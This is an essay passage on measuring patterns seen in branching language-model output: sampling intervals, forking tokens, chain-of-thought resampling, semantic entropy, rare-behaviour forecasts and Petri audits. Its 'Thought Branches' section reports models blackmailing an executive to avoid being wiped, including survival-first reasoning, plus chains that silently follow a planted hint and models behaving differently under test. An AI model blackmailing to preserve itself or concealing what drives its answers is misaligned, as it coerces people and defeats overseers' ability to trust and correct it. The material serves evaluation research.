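Attractors have had the least follow-up of janus's observations. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) reports them in tuned Llama-2 models and attributes them to mode collapse in RLHF. This explanation is plausible but raises the same question about supervised fine-tuning. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) turns janus's edits into a method, using controlled changes to the text to estimate how firmly a model stays in one pattern when its output becomes its next input.

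Yang and colleagues give some reason to think that base models contain something similar. They let the base version of Llama 3 70B write, and whenever it was unsure of the next token, a small tuned model supplied one word. These interventions came mostly near the start, and the branching factor then fell. They interpret this to mean that tuning mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which the base model would already continue in a narrow way. If they are right, janus may have found no attractors in davinci because davinci rarely wrote the openings that lead to them. But a low branching factor shows only that few next tokens are plausible, not that the text would return to the same ending after an edit. On that point, janus's comparison of the two models still rests on a handful of examples.

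## Turning something seen in a tree into a measured result

By reading one continuation after another, janus noticed a pattern in which a lawyer in an invented story walks out too early. Few researchers would plan an experiment to look for this. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports only what such reading turned up. janus had also drafted sections on hypotheses and proposed experiments, but left them out of the post, partly for length and partly because there can be benefits to "sitting with nothing but Observations for a time".

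In a later review of the post, janus explained more fully that little published research covered the open-ended behaviour of language models, and that even less of it took its questions from watching the models instead of choosing them beforehand. Because models behave in so many ways, janus thought it useful to read a lot of raw output before deciding which questions matter.

The argument for reading a tree before designing a test is strongest for behaviour that unfolds over many steps. A test needs an outcome to measure, and few people would list "returns to the same closing sentence after an edit" before seeing a model do it. People who study dynamical systems might, since they routinely look for attractors. Reading first is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and suggests questions that a list drawn up in advance would probably leave out.

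Reading branches is a poor way to learn how often something happens, though. One commenter on janus's post gave text-davinci-002 only the question "Are bugs real?" and checked the probabilities for the start of its answer. "There", which usually led to the evasive reply that there is no simple answer, had a probability of 36 percent. "Yes" had 38 percent, and an opening that led to "Bugs are real" had another 12 percent. A second reader got the same result, but after reading the post had expected about 90 percent for the evasive reply. The post's prompt and the commenter's may have differed slightly in layout, which is a good reason to save the exact prompt.

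### From an impression to a count

The steps from an impression to a number are simple, and most of the work lies in fixing things before generating any text:

1. State the outcome in a sentence that a stranger could apply.
2. Fix the branching point, and save the exact text up to it with the model's name and the settings.
3. Decide how many continuations to generate, and generate them all from that point at temperature 1.
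4. Sort every continuation by the written rule.
5. Count, and report the count with its margin of error.

For the lawyer story, "the narrator quits or leaves the building within the first 150 words" is a much better rule than "the narrator leaves too early", because two readers will disagree about what is too early. The rule also needs a category for texts that stop before the outcome is clear. If the user drops those texts, the rate describes only the stories that resolve quickly.

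People usually use another language model to sort hundreds of texts, and its mistakes matter most when the outcome is rare. Suppose 1 percent of continuations have the outcome, and the sorting model catches all of them but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The measured rate is then about 3 percent, and about two thirds of the flagged texts are errors. The user should therefore read the flagged texts, or at least a random sample of them.

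### How many samples

Suppose the narrator leaves in 7 of 20 continuations. The best single estimate of the rate is 35 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 18 to 57 percent. This is the Wilson interval, which for an observed share p in n samples is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 percent of the time. With 70 of 200 samples, the interval narrows to between 29 and 42 percent. Ten times as many samples make it about a third as wide, because the width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

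If the outcome never appears in n samples, its largest plausible rate r is the one that would produce no hits 5 percent of the time. For 20 samples, (1 − r)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives r = 0.14, so a behaviour that never appeared in 20 continuations could still occur in about one run in seven. After 0 of 300, the limit is about 1 percent. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of samples.

Comparing models takes more samples than most people expect. If the narrator leaves in 7 of 20 continuations from one model and 12 of 20 from another, the difference is 25 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −5 to +55. The user needs about 60 continuations from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

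### Leaves that share a parent

These formulas assume independent samples, and the leaves of a tree usually aren't independent. Suppose a user generates three children from the opening of the doctor story and 20 leaves from each child. If each child already settles whether the doctor is guilty, the 20 leaves below it all agree, so the user has only three independent observations of her guilt. If the true rate is 35 percent, there is a 0.65³, or 27 percent, chance that all three children make her innocent and none of the 60 leaves shows a guilty doctor. A reader who treated the leaves as independent would take that result as evidence for a rate below 5 percent.

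Usually a child only tilts the outcome one way. Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several people per household, and they use the formula

effective number of samples = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of leaves, m is the number under each child, and ρ is the correlation between two leaves of the same child. If ρ is 1, the 60 leaves count as 3. If ρ is only 0.1, they count as about 21. Three children are too few to estimate ρ with any confidence, so the safe course is to start each sample afresh from the branching point. The 60 leaves are still good evidence about what follows each of the three children, which is a different question.

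### Weighting leaves by probability

Leaves from adaptive branching also need weighting by probability, because an unlikely token can get as many leaves as a likely one. Suppose a user in the invented letter example forces each of the three possible next tokens in turn, generates ten continuations after each, and counts how many letters contain bad news.

| Forced token | Probability | Bad news | Contribution |
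|---|---|---|---|
| " brother" | 0.6 | 1 of 10 | 0.06 |
| " lawyer" | 0.3 | 4 of 10 | 0.12 |
| " landlord" | 0.1 | 9 of 10 | 0.09 |

Counting leaves equally gives 14 of 30, or 47 percent. Weighting each group of leaves by its token's probability gives 27 percent, which is the model's rate. The equal count is too high because a third of the leaves come from a branch with a landlord, who would appear in only a tenth of ordinary runs.

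If the forced tokens don't cover the whole distribution, the result is a range as wide as the missing probability. Suppose the three probabilities were 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15 instead. The weighted sum is then 0.28 and the unexplored branches have a total probability of 0.15, so the rate is between 28 and 43 percent, before allowing for sampling error.

Forcing tokens is quite efficient when each branch is weighted by its probability. The standard error is the square root of the sum, over the branches, of w²r(1 − r)/S, where w is a branch's probability, r is the rate of the outcome within it and S is the number of continuations per branch. For the table this gives 7.4 percentage points, against 8.1 for 30 ordinary samples. The error is smaller because the token probabilities are known exactly, so chance affects only the continuations.

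### Forking tokens

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to every position in a text. The paper cites janus's introduction to Loom and Borges's story about a garden of forking paths for the idea of text generation as a branching tree. Its hypothesis is that a text contains a few forking tokens, where swapping one token for another likely one leads to a very different outcome. Some forks are easy to predict. A model working out who is the British head of state will name King Charles if it has just written that the year is 2024, and Queen Elizabeth if it has written 2021. The more interesting possibility was that small words or punctuation marks might also be forking tokens.

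The model first wrote one answer, the base path, by always taking the most probable token. At each position in that answer, the researchers listed up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5 percent, put each one in that position, and had the model generate 30 continuations from there. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracted the final answer from each continuation. Weighting these answers by the token probabilities gives an outcome distribution for each position, which is the chance of each final answer given the text so far.

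The outcome distribution at a position is the weighted average of the distributions that follow each possible next token, so a shift after one token must be balanced by opposite shifts after others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer has a 41 percent chance. One token with probability 0.6 could lower that to 5 percent if another with probability 0.4 raised it to 95 percent, because 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41. The outcome at a forking token therefore depends heavily on which token the sampler draws.

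The researchers used the completion version of GPT-3.5. Analysing one question took about a million tokens and cost about 2 dollars, so they used only about 30 questions per task and spent around 500 dollars. They looked for lasting shifts by fitting a statistical model to the distance between the outcome distribution at each position and the one at the start. They counted a shift, or change point, when the evidence for at least one was more than nine times as strong as the evidence for none.

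| Task | Questions with a change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a coin (CoinFlip) | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of four names (LastLetter) | 63% | 0.30 |
| Multiple-choice maths problems (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Maths problems with free answers (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
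| Short stories with one of two set endings (StoryCloze) | 7% | 0.27 |

LastLetter's 63 percent comes from 30 questions, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 78 percent. That is too wide to rank the middle tasks reliably, but the gap between LastLetter and CoinFlip is too large to attribute to chance.

In one HotpotQA question, the right answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token. There GPT-3.5 named Mia Sara as the American actress born on 19 June 1972 (she was born on that day in 1967), and from then on nearly every continuation ended with her name. A probability display at the end of the text would show almost 100 percent for an answer that had about a 40 percent chance at the beginning. On a physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer, but then began the result with "9" (54 percent)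 instead of "8" (29 percent) and ended on 9.8. In a maths problem, the outcome depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

The survival column measures the chance that a run gets through the whole text without drawing a token that greatly changes the outcome. For a question with two possible answers, that means something like a move from 50 percent to 92. If h is the chance of such a token at one position, survival is the product of (1 − h) over all positions. (The paper prints the formula as one minus the product of the h values, which is probably a slip, since that would rise instead of fall as positions are added.) Small risks accumulate, so if h is 0.02 for 80 tokens, survival is 0.98⁸⁰, or 20 percent. CoinFlip can therefore have low survival and no change points, because a change point has to lie on the path the model took, while survival depends on the tokens it could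 have drawn.

Another oddity in the paper's formula for the outcome distribution is that it multiplies every sampled continuation by its own probability. If the sampler drew the continuations at temperature 1, likely texts already turn up more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice. It would also favour short texts. If every token had probability 0.8, a continuation would weigh about 87 times as much as one 20 tokens longer. Anyone repeating the method should weight by the probability of the forced tokens and count the sampled continuations equally.

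Bigelow and colleagues tested one model, and a path of top tokens is not a typical run. They also speculate that a person who says "hole" by mistake for "hotel" will correct the word, while a language model may go on to write a story about a hole.

### What followed

Almost two years later, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, asked how much of the movement in such charts is real. They generated 200 continuations per branch for 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 per branch for two of them, on two open models with 8 billion parameters, using 1.77 billion tokens in total. With more samples, the outcome curves became smooth except at a few points, where sharp jumps remained. The error shrank almost exactly in proportion to the inverse square root of the sample size, as it would if chance in sampling were the only source of wobble. So most tokens hardly affect the outcome,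 and small bumps in a chart made from 30 samples per branch need no explanation beyond sampling noise. This casts less doubt on the original change points, because that test looked for lasting shifts.

The same paper reduces the number of samples needed by first finding the jumps, then pooling the counts of neighbouring positions between them. With 30 continuations per branch at every fourth token, pooling was equivalent to taking about 3.3 times as many samples. Checking every sixteenth token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error near forks, which means the wider spacing mostly missed them. At the largest jumps, pooling did slightly worse than the raw counts. Nobody has yet shown that the results carry over to bigger models or to open-ended text, which is what most Loom users read.

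One way to reduce computation is to read entropy from a token-probability display and branch only where it is high. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows why this can be unreliable. Entropy-based methods flag positions where the model hesitates between "company" and "company's", although continuing from each alternative shows that nothing depends on the choice. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) still uses the model's confidence to pick a handful of positions in one answer, then generates several new endings from each and takes a majority vote. A few wasted branches do little harm to a vote, but they do harm a claim about which token mattered.

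Resampling from the middle of many unselected texts can also reveal faults in the setup. If the first part and the new ending come from the same sampler with the same settings, the chain rule makes the combined text an ordinary sample, so average accuracy should change no more than chance allows. A larger change means there is a fault in the setup. Yang and colleagues cut answers from a small reasoning model after the 25th or the 200th token, generated new endings, and found that accuracy dropped sharply. They concluded that the early tokens constrained the rest of the answer and that one should branch early. But the cut alone can't lower average accuracy, so something else must have differed, perhaps the decoding settings or the choice of answers to cut.

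### Resampling a chain of thought

For reasoning models, the natural unit is the sentence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that one chain of thought is too little evidence about why a model did something. They study a scenario in which an AI system that handles a company's email learns that the technology chief is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models then blackmail him, and some give reasons that look alarming in their reasoning, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

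The researchers collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four open models, and generated 100 new continuations from each sentence. If a sentence matters, the outcomes should change when the model writes something else in its place. But a model often returns to the same thought two sentences later, so the researchers kept resampling wherever the idea reappeared, until a text reached its end without it. They defined the sentence's resilience as the number of interventions this took.

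Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four interventions, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was between 0.001 and 0.003, which for an outcome with an even chance means a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that laid out the blackmail plan had much larger effects. The counts don't support the explanation that a single chain would suggest, that the model blackmails in order to survive.

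Macar and colleagues call this a null finding, since something inside the network might favour survival without appearing in the text. All the starting chains ended in blackmail, so the results describe what sustains those chains, not how models generally approach the scenario. The sampler ran at temperature 0.7 and cut off the least likely tokens, which made rare turns in the reasoning even rarer.

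A second experiment is relevant to how people use Loom. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or raising ethical considerations to discourage blackmail. They wrote some by hand, took some from other chains or other models, and got the rest by resampling the model at the insertion point and keeping a sentence with the right meaning. The resampled sentences changed the final decision, in some cases eliminating blackmail, while the others barely affected it. The difference was smaller in the text right after the insertion, where the plan changed after 65 percent of handwritten sentences and 67 percent of resampled ones.

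If a typed edit fails to change a story, that is weak evidence that the idea doesn't matter. Picking a sibling branch that already contains the idea is a better test. The larger effect of picking a sibling may have a second cause, though, because a sentence chosen for expressing doubt may also include a first step away from the plan.

The same paper uses a transplant to trace influences that the text never mentions. A reasoning model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt ("A professor thinks the answer is (B)"), and the researchers picked chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted the first sentence of such a chain after the question without the hint, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time. Over 40 questions, the share of continuations giving the hinted answer mostly rose gradually, and no single sentence accounted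 for the rise. The hinted chains also contained the word "Wait" 30 percent less often. A reader looking for the decisive line in such a chain would pick one even though it has no forking token.

In another of the paper's studies, on whether to interview a job applicant, the researchers generated 500 chains for each version of a CV, resampled only once from each sentence, and pooled sentences with similar meanings. A single resample gives almost no information about one sentence, but pooling hundreds of similar sentences showed, for example, that calling an applicant overqualified pushed the model towards answering no.

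### Grouping texts by meaning

Sorting by a written rule works when the user knows the possible outcomes. When the answers are open-ended, the groups have to come from the texts themselves. Suppose ten continuations say who sent a letter, each in different words. Counted as strings, they are ten different answers, with an entropy of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If six of them identify the brother, three the lawyer and one the landlord, the entropy over meanings is 1.30 bits.

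The second figure is semantic entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Nature* to detect invented answers. Their programs put two answers in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. High semantic entropy means that the model gives answers with different meanings on different runs, which is a sign that it is making them up. Low semantic entropy doesn't show that an answer is true, because a model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it every time and score zero.

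With ten samples, the measured entropy cannot exceed 3.32 bits, so it is too low for very varied output. Longer texts are also harder to compare, because two stories may share an ending but differ in everything else, in which case neither implies the other. The user then needs a written rule again, to say which aspect counts.

### Behaviours too rare to sample

Token probabilities can measure behaviour that is impractical to count by sampling, such as something that occurs once in a million runs. Suppose the user forces a forbidden sentence of 12 tokens, one token at a time, and the model gives them a geometric mean probability of 0.4. The whole sentence then has a probability of 0.4¹², or about 1 in 60,000. The user would need around 180,000 sampled runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The sentence's probability is a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour, since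 the model could express the same thing in other words.

A developer also has to worry about prompts nobody has tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure for each test prompt the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and look at the largest values. These follow a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has a probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same factor, here two thirds:

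| Share of prompts | Probability of the behaviour is above |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

A behaviour like this would almost certainly not appear in a test with 1,000 prompts, yet among a million users' prompts the worst one would produce it fairly often. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviour that included help with dangerous chemistry. The forecast assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, which won't be true of prompts from people trying to provoke the behaviour. Outsiders also can't easily apply the method to the leading commercial models, because most of these no longer return logprobs and can only be sampled.

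### Audits that go back and branch

Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the browsing. One language model, the auditor, plays the user and invents a setting for the model under test. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on traits such as flattery or deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs with version 3.

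Petri's auditor can roll a conversation back to an earlier point, as Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes. The target then has no memory of the abandoned branch, but the auditor remembers all of it. In the running example, the auditor plays someone at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. A Loom user who edits a prompt and compares the branches does much the same thing.

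The instructions for that example tell the auditor to roll back "liberally" whenever the target declines or is lukewarm. This is automated curation, so it makes bad replies turn up more often. If the target goes along with the plan in 10 percent of attempts, an auditor that makes eight independent attempts has a 57 percent chance of getting at least one bad reply. A high score shows that an auditor can bring the behaviour out, but it is a poor measure of how often a real user would meet it. The judge can at least see the abandoned branches, on a single timeline with the branch points marked. Rolling back to try a new approach also isn't resampling, because the prompt changes each time. To get a rate, someone has to take the branch that went wrong, keep the text before the bad reply unchanged, and generate a few hundred replies from there.

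Even then the rate may not carry over to real use, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Version 2 of Petri, from January 2026, added a classifier that checks whether the auditor's moves look realistic, but Anthropic had no firm evidence at the time of how much that version's changes reduced test awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Version 3 has an add-on called Dish that runs the tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

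### What a reader still catches

A rule sorts texts only by the differences it specifies. In the StoryCloze task, Bigelow and colleagues asked for stories with one of two given endings and recorded which ending came out. If the model had given every hero the same name and every plot the same turn, its score would not have changed, though anyone reading several of the stories in a row would have noticed.

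A person reading siblings side by side also notices when the rule is wrong. The narrator who "leaves the building" may have gone out to fetch a colleague, or the model may have ended the story after two lines and started another, as in the wedding anecdote. Such texts tend to be put in the "other" category or counted as ordinary hits. Growth in the "other" category is often the first sign that the question needs rewriting, and reading the texts in it returns the user to the approach janus recommended, looking without having decided what matters.

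To measure something noticed in a tree, a user needs a new rule for sorting continuations and a new batch to apply it to. Reading thirty continuations of 200 words each takes about 25 minutes, and the user can check the sorting in the same sitting by reading ten random continuations from each category.
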